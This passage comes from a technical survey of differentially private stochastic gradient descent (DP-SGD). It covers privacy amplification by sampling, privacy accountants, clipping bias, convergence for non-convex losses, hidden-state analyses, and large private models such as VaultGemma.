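Sampling therefore reduces ε to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), and a similar calculation shows that this bound also holds for the comparison in the other direction. With q = 0.01, sampling reduces ε = 1 to 0.017, but ε = 8 only to 3.4. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018) gives a looser rule, about qε(1 + e^ε), and also concludes that amplification by sampling works well only if the step is already fairly private without it.

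For Gaussian noise, Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, reduce the whole comparison to one dimension. They fix the batch of shared records, subtract its sum from both distributions, and rotate the coordinates until the extra record's gradient lies along a single axis. The noise is the same in every direction, so the other axes carry no information. In units of C, the worst case is then to distinguish

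N(0, z²) from (1 − q)·N(0, z²) + q·N(1, z²).

The privacy loss per step doesn't depend on the number of parameters. It is the same for a model with a billion parameters as for one with two, although the larger model's noise vector is much longer. The argument uses a form of convexity of the Rényi divergence, which measures the distance between the two distributions, but it doesn't require the training loss to be convex.

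If the noisy value along that axis is v, the privacy loss is ln(1 − q + q·exp((2v − 1)/(2z²))). For z = 4 and v = 4, one standard deviation above zero, the loss is 0.22 without sampling and 0.0024 with a sampling rate of q = 0.01. At four standard deviations, the loss with the same sampling is only 0.016.

The privacy gained from random sampling depends on keeping the contents of each batch secret. If the trainer published them, an observer could ignore the steps that didn't use the extra record and study only those that did, where only the noise would obscure the record's contribution.

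**Composition covers the whole run.** The gradients at step t depend on θₜ₋₁, which depends on all the earlier noisy sums. The privacy bound for each step still holds, because it applies to every possible θ, even one that an attacker picked. An adaptive composition theorem, which lets each mechanism depend on earlier outputs, then combines the bounds for the individual steps into one bound for all T noisy sums.

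By post-processing, publishing every intermediate model θ₁, …, θ_T causes no more privacy loss than publishing that list. Abadi and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who knows the training procedure, sees the parameters and may even control all the other records. In a last-iterate analysis, the attacker sees only θ_T. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) shows that, for some problems, this assumption allows more iterations without more privacy loss.

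### Why the shape of the loss does not matter

The proof does not depend on the curvature of the loss, or on training converging or reaching a minimum. DP-SGD's guarantee covers the noisy gradient sums, so it holds whatever model they produce. If the step size is far too large and training diverges, the model is useless but has the same privacy guarantee. Objective perturbation's guarantee, by contrast, holds only at the exact minimiser.

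In the two-well example from the last section, 100 records had the loss (θ² − 1)²/4, the extra record had (θ² − 4)²/4, and some outputs of objective perturbation revealed that the extra record was absent. If we instead run DP-SGD with C = 1 and the full dataset in every batch, the gradients of the 100 records are all zero at θ = 1, and the extra record's gradient is −3, which clipping shortens to −1. The noisy sum is N(0, z²) without the extra record and N(−1, z²) with it. Both distributions cover the whole real line, so every value of the next θ is possible with either dataset.

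The loss does not have to be differentiable everywhere. Bassily and colleagues point out that their results also hold with subgradients, the slopes of lines that touch a convex graph from below, which exist even at its corners. For privacy alone, any rule that computes a vector from θ and one record would work, because clipping bounds the vector's length. Neural networks built from rectified linear units, max(0, x), have corners throughout. Corners like these broke the proof for objective perturbation, but in DP-SGD the software picks a slope at each one.

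The trainer is also free to choose how to use the noisy sums. Momentum combines the current sum with earlier ones, and adaptive optimisers such as AdaGrad rescale each coordinate according to past values. Both use only quantities that are already private, and Abadi and colleagues list them among the methods their approach can support.

Redberg and colleagues note another practical advantage of DP-SGD, which is that it can stop after any number of steps because the privacy loss accumulates with each step. If the trainer looks at the models to decide when to stop, it is always safe to count the privacy loss for all T planned steps, but counting only the steps actually taken requires a composition theorem that allows the stopping time to depend on earlier outputs. Abadi and colleagues avoided the issue by fixing the number of steps and the privacy parameters beforehand.

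### Adding up the loss: a full-batch example

The simplest case to calculate has q = 1, so that every record takes part in every step. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define a mechanism as μ-GDP if telling two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) with a single draw. Each full-batch step is 1/z-GDP. They also prove the rule from the first section for combining values of μ, by which T steps give

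μ = √T / z.

With T = 100 and z = 10, this gives μ = 1.

To convert μ = 1 into ε and δ, we use the Gaussian condition from the first section:

δ = Φ(1/2 − ε) − e^ε · Φ(−1/2 − ε).

At ε = 4.38, the first term is about 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is about 4.2 × 10⁻⁵. Their difference is δ = 10⁻⁵, so the run is (4.38, 10⁻⁵)-differentially private. Basic composition would have given a much larger ε of about 45, the sum over a hundred steps that each have ε = 0.447 at δ = 10⁻⁷.

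An attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 9% of members in this run. Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 basically non-private. However, they use replace-one neighbours, for which the sensitivity of the clipped sum is 2C. Under that definition, our run has μ = 2, and its ε at the same δ is about 10.

### From strong composition to numerical accountants

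Most training runs use small random batches, which make the total privacy loss harder to calculate. Early proofs found an (ε, δ) guarantee for each step and then combined them. Bassily and colleagues sampled one record at a time for n² steps and proved privacy using a bound for the Gaussian noise, amplification by sampling, and the advanced composition theorem given earlier. Instead of clipping gradients, they assumed that every gradient had length at most L. Their paper is about convex problems, but they use convexity only to bound the error, not to prove privacy.

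Their formula requires noise of L√(32 ln(n/δ) ln(1/δ))/ε on each gradient, which is about 87L for 10,000 records, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Under the Gaussian approximation described below, about 7.5L is enough for the same number of steps and the same replace-one definition of neighbouring datasets. Redberg and colleagues describe the initial version, which uses standard strong composition, as not quite practical.

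The waste comes from reducing each step to a single (ε, δ) pair, which keeps only a limit that the privacy loss rarely exceeds. The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues keeps more of the distribution. For each of a range of positive numbers k, it computes the logarithm of the average of exp(k × privacy loss), which we can call A(k). These quantities simply add up over the steps, even when each step depends on the ones before. Only at the end does the accountant convert the totals into a guarantee, using Markov's inequality:

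δ = min over k of exp(A(k) − kε).

A Gaussian mechanism has A(k) = k(k + 1)μ²/2, which is k(k + 1)/2 in the full-batch example, where μ = 1. Setting δ = 10⁻⁵ gives ε = (k + 1)/2 + 11.5/k. The whole number k that minimizes ε is 5, which gives ε = 5.3. This is far below the 45 from basic composition but above the exact 4.38, because Markov's inequality is not tight.

For sampled batches, Abadi and colleagues proved that DP-SGD guarantees (ε, δ)-differential privacy if z is at least a constant times q√(T ln(1/δ))/ε, provided that ε is not too large. Strong composition requires z to be larger by a further factor of √ln(T/δ). The first two rows of the table give the values of ε they calculated for q = 0.01, z = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and the third comes from the Gaussian approximation.

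| | T = 10,000 (100 passes over the data) | T = 40,000 (400 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong composition | 9.34 | 24.22 |
| Moments accountant | 1.26 | 2.55 |
| Gaussian approximation | 0.94 | 2.03 |

*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) turned the same idea into a privacy definition, which bounds the Rényi divergence between the outputs on neighbouring datasets. The divergence of order k + 1 is A(k)/k, so the two approaches track the same information. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang then removed restrictions from the analysis of sampled batches. They gave a numerically stable way to compute the divergence at any order, and showed that the divergence added by one step falls with the square of the sampling probability q. Halving q therefore allows about four times as many steps for the same total divergence.

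The Gaussian approximation rests on a central limit theorem that Dong and colleagues proved for privacy. When many steps each leak very little, the run as a whole behaves like one Gaussian mechanism. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) applies this to neural networks, which typically train for tens of thousands of steps. With Poisson sampling the approximation is

μ ≈ q·√(T(e^{1/z²} − 1)).

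In the example with T = 10,000, this gives μ = 0.254 and hence ε = 0.94. The formula is quick to compute and usually close, but it is an approximation that can underestimate ε, so a published guarantee needs a proven upper bound.

The formula also shows how sampling saves computation. For large z, e^{1/z²} − 1 is close to 1/z², so μ ≈ q√T/z. Reaching μ = 0.254 in 10,000 full-batch steps would require z = 394 instead of 4, but a full batch also contains 100 times as many gradients, so the noise per gradient is almost the same. Sampling therefore cuts the number of gradients to compute by a factor of 100 over the same number of steps, with little change in the noise relative to the signal. When z is small, sampling needs more noise per gradient than a full batch to reach the same μ, because e^{1/z²} − 1 is much larger than 1/z². At z = 0.5, the two values are 54 and 4.

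More recent accountants compute the distribution of the privacy loss directly instead of tracking its moments. When the steps are independent, the distribution of the total loss is the convolution of each step's distribution, and a fast Fourier transform can calculate it to high accuracy. Redberg and colleagues conclude that numerical methods now compute DP-SGD's privacy loss very precisely. The main software libraries for private training, TensorFlow Privacy, JAX Privacy and Opacus, include accounting tools.

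However, better accounting cannot make very small noise safe. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) studies one pass over shuffled data, in which every record appears in exactly one of M batches. It proves that if z is below 1/√(2 ln M), a worst-case attacker does much better than guessing. For M = 10,000, this threshold is 0.23. Below it, the bound implies an attack whose false positive and false negative rates are both at most 27%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Splitting the data into more batches does little to lower the threshold. The paper extends the result to Poisson sampling, up to constant factors.

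### Where the generality ends

The proof allows any loss, but it requires a separate gradient for each record. Standard software for training neural networks computes one gradient for the whole batch because that is faster. Clipping this batch gradient to length C would limit its sensitivity to at most 2C, but the gradient could then never be longer than C, however many records the batch contained, and the noise would overwhelm it. DP-SGD instead clips each record's gradient separately, so the sum of the gradients can grow with the batch while its sensitivity stays at C.

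Computing a separate gradient for each record makes training slower and uses more memory. For a model with a million parameters, storing the gradients of 600 records takes 600 million numbers. Abadi and colleagues reduced the memory needed by processing the records in smaller groups and adding noise only after they had clipped all the gradients. They also wrote a TensorFlow operator for per-record gradients, which at the time could not handle convolutional layers. In their experiments on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, they trained the convolutional layers on other, public images and then kept them fixed. Even so, private training took about 180 seconds per pass, compared with 40 for non-private training.

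Some models have no per-record gradient to compute. Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, rescales each feature by subtracting its mean over the batch and dividing by its standard deviation. If a feature has the values 1 and 3 in a batch of two records, normalisation turns them into −1 and +1. If a third record with the value 11 joins the batch, the first two become −0.93 and −0.46. The second record's normalised feature has changed sign, and its gradient may change completely, even though the record itself is the same.

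With batch normalisation, clipping no longer gives a sensitivity of C. The extra record adds one clipped gradient and can also change every other clipped gradient in the batch by up to 2C. With 600 other records in the batch, the only general bound on the sensitivity is 1,201C. Batch normalisation also stores running averages of the means and variances in the finished model, and DP-SGD adds no noise to those. The usual remedy is to replace batch normalisation with layer or group normalisation, which compute their statistics within a single record.

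Contrastive losses cause a similar problem. They train a model to give related items, such as an image and its caption, similar internal representations, and to push unrelated items apart. The unrelated items are usually the other records in the batch, so every term of the loss depends on many people's data. One solution is to take the unrelated items from a public dataset, so that each term again involves only one private record. Another is to bound the sensitivity of the whole batch gradient and scale the noise to that bound. The rest of the proof still holds, because sampling and composition require only a known bound on how much one record can change the sum.

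## What does DP-SGD still lose when the loss is not convex?

DP-SGD is still private when the loss is not convex, but it is no longer guaranteed to find a good model. For convex losses, we can prove a bound on how far the final loss is above the minimum. No such bound exists for non-convex losses in general, because finding a point near the global minimum is intractable even without privacy. For some convex problems, we can also prove that the final model is more private than the accounting in the last section shows, but very little of that improvement carries over to neural networks.

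### Settling for a small gradient

Since finding the global minimum can't be guaranteed in general, most theoretical work aims for a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, or at least a point where the gradient is small. This is a much weaker goal, because a stationary point need not be a minimum. For example, the two-well loss n(θ² − 1)²/4 has zero gradient at the bottom of each well, but also at θ = 0, the top of the hump between them.

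A second-order stationary point must also have no direction in which the loss curves strongly downwards. This rules out the hump and saddle points, which are minima in some directions and maxima in others, but not poor local minima. If we add 0.2nθ to the two-well loss, the right-hand well moves to θ = 0.88, where the loss is 0.19n, and the left-hand well moves to θ = −1.09, where the loss is −0.21n. Both wells are second-order stationary points.

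A rough calculation shows how small plain noisy gradient descent can make the gradient. Over T steps, the squared norm of the average gradient falls like 1/T, but the noise needed to keep those steps private adds an error of about dT/(nε)². The two terms are equal at about T = nε/√d. The gradient of the summed loss then has a norm of about n^(1/2)·d^(1/4)/ε^(1/2), which was the best known rate before 2022.

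*Faster Rates of Convergence to Stationary Points in Differentially Private Optimization* (Arora, Bassily and colleagues, 2022) improved the rate by changing the algorithm. The method computes a fresh noisy gradient only occasionally. In between, it estimates how much the gradient has changed since the previous step and adds that change to a running estimate. If each record's loss has smoothness β, one record can alter the change by at most β times the distance just moved, so small steps need little noise.

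Lowy, Ullman and Wright (2024), in *How to Make the Gradients Small Privately*, noticed that this guarantee improves when training starts from a lower loss. They use half the privacy budget to find a good starting point and the other half to run the method of Arora and colleagues from there. Their rate is better when d is below nε, but it requires a starting point whose total loss is within about d/ε of the minimum. No efficient algorithm finds such a point for every non-convex loss.

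The table gives these rates for the summed loss with n = 1,000,000 and ε = 1. It leaves out logarithms and constants, including L and β, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

| | Norm of the total gradient | d = 10,000 | d = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any point at all | n | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Best rate before 2022 | n^(1/2)·d^(1/4)/ε^(1/2) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Arora and colleagues | (nd)^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) | 2,200 | 46,000 |
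| Lowy and colleagues | d^(2/3)/ε | 460 | no improvement |
| Lower bound for any private method | √d/ε | 100 | 10,000 |

Arora and colleagues proved the lower bound, which holds even for convex losses. Nobody has closed the gap between this bound and the best rate for general non-convex losses. Once d reaches (nε)², which is a trillion parameters in this example, even the lower bound is no smaller than the gradient at an arbitrary point.

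For the expected loss on new data, the rates apply to the gradient per record. Arora and colleagues reach n^(−1/3) + (√d/(nε))^(1/2) for first-order stationary points. In 2023, Liu and colleagues published a second-order rate that replaces the exponent 1/2 with 3/7. Tao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Second-Order Convergence in Private Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization*, found that the proof of this second-order rate omitted the variance of the gradients near saddle points, and corrected the exponent to 2/5. Their algorithm uses the privacy noise to escape saddle points. When the gradient becomes small, it keeps taking noisy steps, and if the parameters drift far enough away, it treats the point as a saddle and continues. *Finding Differentially Private Second Order Stationary Points in Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) reports an exponent of 1/2 for a related class of problems, in which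 an inner step maximises over a second set of variables.

### When a small gradient means a good model

For some non-convex losses, every stationary point is a global minimum. The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition ensures this by requiring the loss to be close to its lowest value wherever the gradient is small. Lowy and colleagues reach the optimal rate of √d/ε under this condition, and note that networks with more parameters than they need to fit the data often satisfy it. But their theorems also assume finite bounds L and β over all parameter values, and even the two-parameter network a·tanh(wx) has no finite L.

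Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Non-convex Learning*, argue that a small gradient is weak evidence of how close a model is to the best one. They instead bound the expected loss on new data for fully connected networks of any depth with one output. They analyse a version of DP-SGD that projects the parameters back into a fixed region after each step. If the layers are very wide, the network is almost linear in its parameters near their random starting values, so the problem is close to convex.

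The bound has three parts. The first is the loss of the best such nearly linear model, the second falls like 1/√T over T steps, and the third is the added loss from privacy, which grows like m²√T/(nε)² for n records and layers of width m. With 60,000 records, ε = 1 and 10,000 steps, this last expression is 0.03 for a width of 1,000 and 2.8 for a width of 10,000, leaving out factors for the depth and other constants. The theorem's approximation requires wide layers, but every doubling of the width requires twice as many records to keep the privacy term the same.

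*Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Mukherjee and Liu, 2025) proves, without special assumptions about the network, that a single run of DP-SGD converges with probability one on smooth non-convex losses if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. But this guarantee applies only as the number of steps goes to infinity, and with a fixed noise multiplier, the privacy loss computed by composition then grows without limit.

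### Clipping bias

The rates for stationary points assume that no gradient is longer than L. DP-SGD limits gradient length by clipping, which reversed one coordinate of the step in the last section's three-record example. Clipping can also reverse the whole step and make training converge to the wrong point.

Suppose ten records each have the loss (θ − a)²/2, with a = 0 for nine of them and a = 100 for the tenth. The total loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 10. At θ = 5, nine gradients are 5 and one is −95. Their sum is −50, so ordinary gradient descent increases θ. With C = 1, nine clipped gradients are +1 and one is −1. Their sum is +8, so DP-SGD decreases θ on average.

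The clipped gradients cancel only at θ = 1/9, where the true gradient is still −98.9, and more steps don't help. Setting C = 90 would remove the bias at the minimum, since no gradient there is longer than 90, but it would also make the noise 90 times larger.

Clipping causes bias even in this example, where the loss is convex. But the clipped gradients are the exact gradients of another convex loss, which grows linearly far from each record, so DP-SGD still solves a well-defined problem. The same is true of any convex generalised linear model, because each record's gradient is a multiple of its feature vector x, and clipping only shortens it. For a neural network, the clipped gradients are generally not the gradients of any function, so DP-SGD has no modified objective to minimise.

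Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) measured how much harm clipping can do on smooth non-convex losses. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD*, restate their bound. If s is the standard deviation of the records' gradients around their average, one term in the bound on the total gradient is a constant times

n·min(s, s²/C).

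Taking more steps or smaller steps does not reduce this term. In the example, s = 30, so with C = 1 the expression equals 300, while the actual gradient where training settles is 98.9.

DP-SGD can converge to a true stationary point if the clipping threshold C exceeds the norm of every gradient. Clipping also leaves little error if the records' gradients are similar. If the gradients scatter evenly around their average, clipping shortens deviations on opposite sides equally, and Chen, Wu and Hong (2020) proved convergence for gradient distributions that are close to symmetric. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (2025) gives guarantees that hold with high probability at any clipping level. For non-convex losses, it requires smoothness only where the loss is not far above its starting value, which is easier for a network to satisfy than a smoothness bound over all parameters.

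### Does hiding the intermediate models help?

The standard accounting assumes an attacker sees every intermediate model, but trainers often release only the final one. A last-iterate analysis, also called a hidden-state analysis, bounds how much that final model reveals by itself.

In *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, Feldman, Mironov and colleagues showed that later steps can protect a record used earlier. Suppose DP-SGD uses a record only in the first step, where it changes the parameters by at most ηC. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, later steps never increase this difference, and each adds fresh noise. After T steps, the final model is at least as private for this record as a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1/(z√T). After 100 steps, μ is therefore a tenth of its value after one step, but a record used in the last step gets no such benefit.

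Most training runs use each record many times, and the 2018 bound for such runs still grows with the number of steps. In *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Altschuler and Talwar proved that the growth stops if training also keeps the parameters inside a region of diameter D. They considered only the last m steps. Whatever happened earlier, two runs on neighbouring datasets are at most D apart when those steps begin. The privacy loss is therefore at most the loss from m ordinary private steps, which grows with m, plus the loss from a gap of D masked by m rounds of noise, which falls as m grows. The two are about equal when m = D/(qηL), and running DP-SGD for longer causes no further privacy loss. A matching lower bound shows that this bound is tight up to a constant factor for a wide range of settings.

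For logistic regression with 10,000 records, batches of 100, L = 1 and D = 10, the largest step size the theorem allows is 0.08. At that step size, the privacy loss levels off after roughly 12,500 steps, or 125 passes over the data. With a step size a tenth as large, it levels off after roughly 1,250 passes.

### A loss that remembers every step

The argument fails for non-convex losses because a step can move two runs apart. Near the hump of the two-well loss, each full-batch step without clipping multiplies a small gap between the runs by about 1 + ηn. Altschuler and Talwar wrote that convexity appeared to be essential.

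Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, confirmed that no improvement is possible for all losses, by building one whose final parameter contains everything an attacker could learn from the whole run. The model has a single parameter. Its larger digits store a running total of the evidence that the extra record is present, and its smaller digits hold the latest noisy sum. At each step, the gradient does three things:

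1. It separates the two parts by rounding the parameter to the nearest ten. For example, 120.75 means a total of 0.12 and a latest noisy sum of 0.75.
2. It computes how strongly the latest sum suggests that the extra record is present. With z = 1 and q = 0.1, the value 0.75 adds evidence of 0.028, which rounds to 0.03.
3. It adds this to the total, which becomes 150 in the stored form, and erases the 0.75 to make room for the next noisy sum.

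Clipping would normally prevent such large updates, so Annamalai uses ten billion identical records that each supply a tiny part of the update. The final total is the log-likelihood ratio for the whole run, which is the best possible statistic for telling the two datasets apart. In 10,000 training runs per setting, with ε between 1 and 10, the privacy loss measured from the final parameter matched the standard accounting.

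No one would train with this loss, and Annamalai leaves open whether the result extends to common losses, such as cross-entropy with rectified linear units. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) came closer to practice by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They inserted an artificial gradient of length C, always along the same parameter. When they inserted it at every step, the final model leaked as much as the standard accounting allows.

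Over T steps, the artificial gradient moves that parameter by TηC, while the accumulated noise has standard deviation √T·ηzC. The ratio is √T/z, which equals the μ that composition gives for full-batch training. This agrees with the convex theorem, where the privacy loss also stops growing only after there have been enough steps for the record to move the parameters across the whole region.

When Cebere and colleagues inserted the gradient only every 5 or 25 steps, the measured leak fell below the amount given by the privacy accounting. To see whether a worse loss could close the gap, they designed one that pushes the parameter away from a threshold, so that after a single use of the record, every later step widens the difference it made. When batches were large relative to the noise, this loss preserved all the information from that first step. With small batches, some of the information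 faded, but the leak levelled off above zero, whereas in the convex case it would keep shrinking. Annamalai's construction relies on large batches, so it does not rule out some benefit with small ones.

### Positive results for non-convex losses

Several theorems bound the privacy loss of DP-SGD on a non-convex loss, even if training never stops. The theorems below all require the parameters to stay in a bounded region. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (Asoodeh and Diaz, 2023) proves such a bound without assuming convexity or smoothness. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) points out that in full-batch training this result reduces to output perturbation, with the region's diameter D as the sensitivity.

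Chien and Li's theorem requires the change in the gradient to be bounded by a constant times a power of the distance the parameters move. Smoothness is the case where that power is 1. If the loss is smooth, each step multiplies the gap between two runs by at most a fixed factor c, which is 1 + ηnβ for full-batch steps. Chien and Li use this bound to track the gap through training. Noise from many steps can still help hide the gap, but each extra step helps less than the one before, by a factor of c². Even infinitely many steps help only as much as 1/(c² − 1) steps in the convex case.

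This example uses full-batch training with 10,000 records, C = 1, z = 100, β = 1, D = 10 and η = 0.00001, and, like Chien and Li, replace-one neighbours. These values give c = 1.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per parameter in each step. The table shows where each bound on μ levels off.

| Analysis | What it assumes | Level of μ |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | nothing about the loss | none; 2 after 10,000 steps |
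| Chien and Li, convex case | convex and smooth loss, bounded region | about 28 |
| Chien and Li, non-convex case | smooth loss, bounded region | at least 4,600 |
| Asoodeh and Diaz | bounded region | about 10,000 |
| Liang and colleagues | smooth loss, bounded region | at least 11,000 |

The composition bound stays below the non-convex bound of 4,600 for about 50 billion steps, so the non-convex theorems are of no use here. The convex bound of 28 is also too large to guarantee meaningful privacy, but it falls to a useful 1.6 if η is 20 times larger and z = 400. The non-convex bound stays above 350 with those settings.

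Liang and colleagues give a simpler formula than Chien and Li, but in effect it counts only the noise of the last step, which must hide a gap as wide as the whole region. They trained an image network with step size 0.1, noise of 0.002 on the averaged gradient and regions at least 20 wide. With these settings, their bound on the Rényi divergence of order α is more than five billion times α. The privacy loss they estimated with a membership inference attack leveled off during training, but an attack gives only a lower bound, so this does not show that the model was private.

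Real networks meet these assumptions only in part. A trainer can keep the parameters in a bounded region, without weakening the privacy guarantee, by projecting them back after every step. Standard DP-SGD does not do this, and Cebere and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic for large networks. A network with smooth activations such as tanh has a finite β inside such a region. However, Chien and Li acknowledge that the constants become large for neural networks, and a larger β weakens their bound.

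Networks with rectified linear units fail the continuity condition because their gradients jump at the corners. Annamalai's loss also fails it, because rounding makes its gradient jump. For these networks, neither Chien and Li's guarantee nor Annamalai's counterexample establishes how much privacy a trainer gains by releasing only the final model.

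## How did DP-SGD become the default, and what has it trained?

DP-SGD became the default because machine learning moved to neural networks, which the proof for objective perturbation does not cover. When Chaudhuri, Kifer and their colleagues developed objective perturbation between 2008 and 2012, logistic regression and support vector machines were standard tools, so requiring a convex loss was reasonable. In 2012, a deep convolutional network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within a few years, most research on images and text used neural networks.

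Shokri and Shmatikov trained neural networks with noisy updates in 2015, but they counted the privacy loss for each parameter separately. Abadi and colleagues calculated that the total privacy loss, ε, for one participant exceeded several thousand on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. Using gradient clipping and the moments accountant, they trained networks on the same digits with ε below 10.

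*Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) traces the same path from objective and output perturbation to DP-SGD, and adds that later alternatives often rely on restrictive assumptions or scale poorly. PATE, a rival method from 2016, works with any kind of model. It trains many models on separate parts of the private data and uses their noisy votes to label public data, from which a final "student" model learns (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026, *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*). DP-SGD trains only one model and needs no public data.

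### Image classifiers and early language models

The first private networks were small and less accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Abadi and colleagues reached 73% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 80% for the same design without privacy.

Six years later, De, Berrada and colleagues reached 81.4% at the same ε without any public images (*Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, 2022). They still used DP-SGD, but with batches of thousands of images and with group normalisation instead of batch normalisation. They also averaged each image's gradient over several altered copies, such as shifted or mirrored ones. They did this before clipping, so each image still contributed a single vector of length at most C.

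Pre-training on public data helped even more. De and colleagues fine-tuned a large pre-trained network on ImageNet and reached an accuracy only about four percentage points below the best non-private result of the time. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. If the trainer fine-tunes just the last layer, the problem is convex and objective perturbation can compete with DP-SGD.

Researchers took the same route with language models. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2022) froze a pre-trained model, RoBERTa-Large, and trained small added matrices on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) found that larger pre-trained models gave better private results. This was surprising because the noise vector gets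 longer as the number of parameters grows.

| | Task | ε | Accuracy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abadi and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 98.3% |
| Abadi and colleagues | MNIST | 8 | 97% | 98.3% |
| Abadi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, partly pre-trained | 8 | 73% | 80% |
| De and colleagues | CIFAR-10, from scratch | 8 | 81.4% | over 95% |
| De and colleagues | ImageNet, pre-trained | 0.5 | 83.8% | 91% |
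| De and colleagues | ImageNet, pre-trained | 8 | 86.7% | 91% |
| Yu and colleagues | MNLI, pre-trained | 6.7 | 87.8% | 90.2% |

Training a language model privately from scratch was much harder. In *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT*, Anil, Ghazi and colleagues (2022) used batches of up to two million examples. Their model predicted 60.5% of hidden words correctly at an ε of about 5, compared with roughly 70% for the non-private version.

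### Libraries

Software then made DP-SGD easy to apply to new architectures. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes the three main libraries. TensorFlow Privacy, which Google released in 2019, wraps an existing optimiser so that it clips gradients and adds noise. Opacus, from 2021, does the same for PyTorch by hooking into the pass that computes gradients. JAX-Privacy replaces the standard gradient function with one that clips each record's gradient, and lets the user choose how many records to process at once. All three let the user keep most of an ordinary training program. Objective perturbation has no comparable shortcut, and each new model needs new bounds on its gradient and curvature.

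The developers of JAX-Privacy measured how much private training reduces speed on one consumer graphics card. For models with about 10 million parameters, the table shows the examples processed per second as a share of the rate for non-private training in the same framework.

| | JAX-Privacy | Opacus |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 48% | 10% |
| State-space model | 100% | 14% |
| Transformer | 75% | 64% |

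They tested their own library against a competitor, using default settings and synthetic data, so the gap between the columns may be smaller in practice. They also warn that bugs in private training are hard to notice, because a mistake that weakens the noise or the clipping makes the model train better.

### Scaling laws for private language models

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training. Developers use such laws to decide how to use a fixed amount of computing. A well-known rule for non-private language models is to train on about 20 tokens, or word pieces, per parameter.

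McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out scaling laws for private training. They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in hidden words, using clipped gradients and the Adam optimiser. They kept the actual batch size at 1,024 and tested 18 values of the noise-batch ratio zC/B, which is the standard deviation of the noise on the average gradient of a batch of B records. Afterwards, they used a privacy accountant to calculate which combinations of ε, dataset size and batch size would produce each noise level.

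This saved a lot of computation, but it assumes that batch size affects the loss only through the noise. They expect this assumption to understate the benefit of large batches.

For the same amount of computing, the best private model is much smaller than the best non-private one. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters with privacy, compared with about 10 billion without it. For ε between 1 and 10, a good private run uses 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter instead of 20. Most of the computing goes into large batches, because DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to a batch's summed gradient regardless of the batch's size.

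More computing eventually stops helping. With 100 million people's data and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found little or no benefit beyond about 10²⁰ operations, where the best model had 114 million parameters. Further improvement requires more data or a larger ε, but raising ε alone also has diminishing returns. When z is already small, ε grows very quickly as z shrinks, so a much larger ε allows only slightly less noise. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best number of tokens per parameter behaved more as it does at ε = 1 than as it does without privacy.

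Following the non-private rule therefore wastes computing. A model with 335 million parameters, trained in batches of 1,295, is close to what that rule recommends, but it learned very little at most privacy budgets. The best private configuration used a fifth of the computing to match the best of three plausible alternatives, one of which was that model. For a billion-parameter model, the paper suggests data from a billion people, an ε of about 10, and 10²³ operations.

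### VaultGemma

Google used these laws to build VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters and public weights (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). It trained the model from scratch with DP-SGD on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as its Gemma 2 models. When released in September 2025, VaultGemma was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

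Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 Google TPUs, with a noise multiplier of 0.61 and an average batch of 517,989 sequences. That comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over the data and 53,000 tokens per parameter.

The batch is large because averaging over more records reduces the noise. Noise of standard deviation 0.61C on each of a billion parameters forms a vector about 19,400C long. Dividing by 518,000 records reduces its length to 0.04C, while the average clipped gradient can be up to C long. With a batch of 1,000 records and the same z, the noise would be 19 times as long as the longest possible average gradient.

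With these settings, the Gaussian approximation underestimates ε, giving about 0.26 where Sinha and colleagues report 2.0. The noise per step is so low that most of δ comes from rare single steps in which the noisy sum is strong evidence that a particular record was included, and the approximation doesn't account for these steps.

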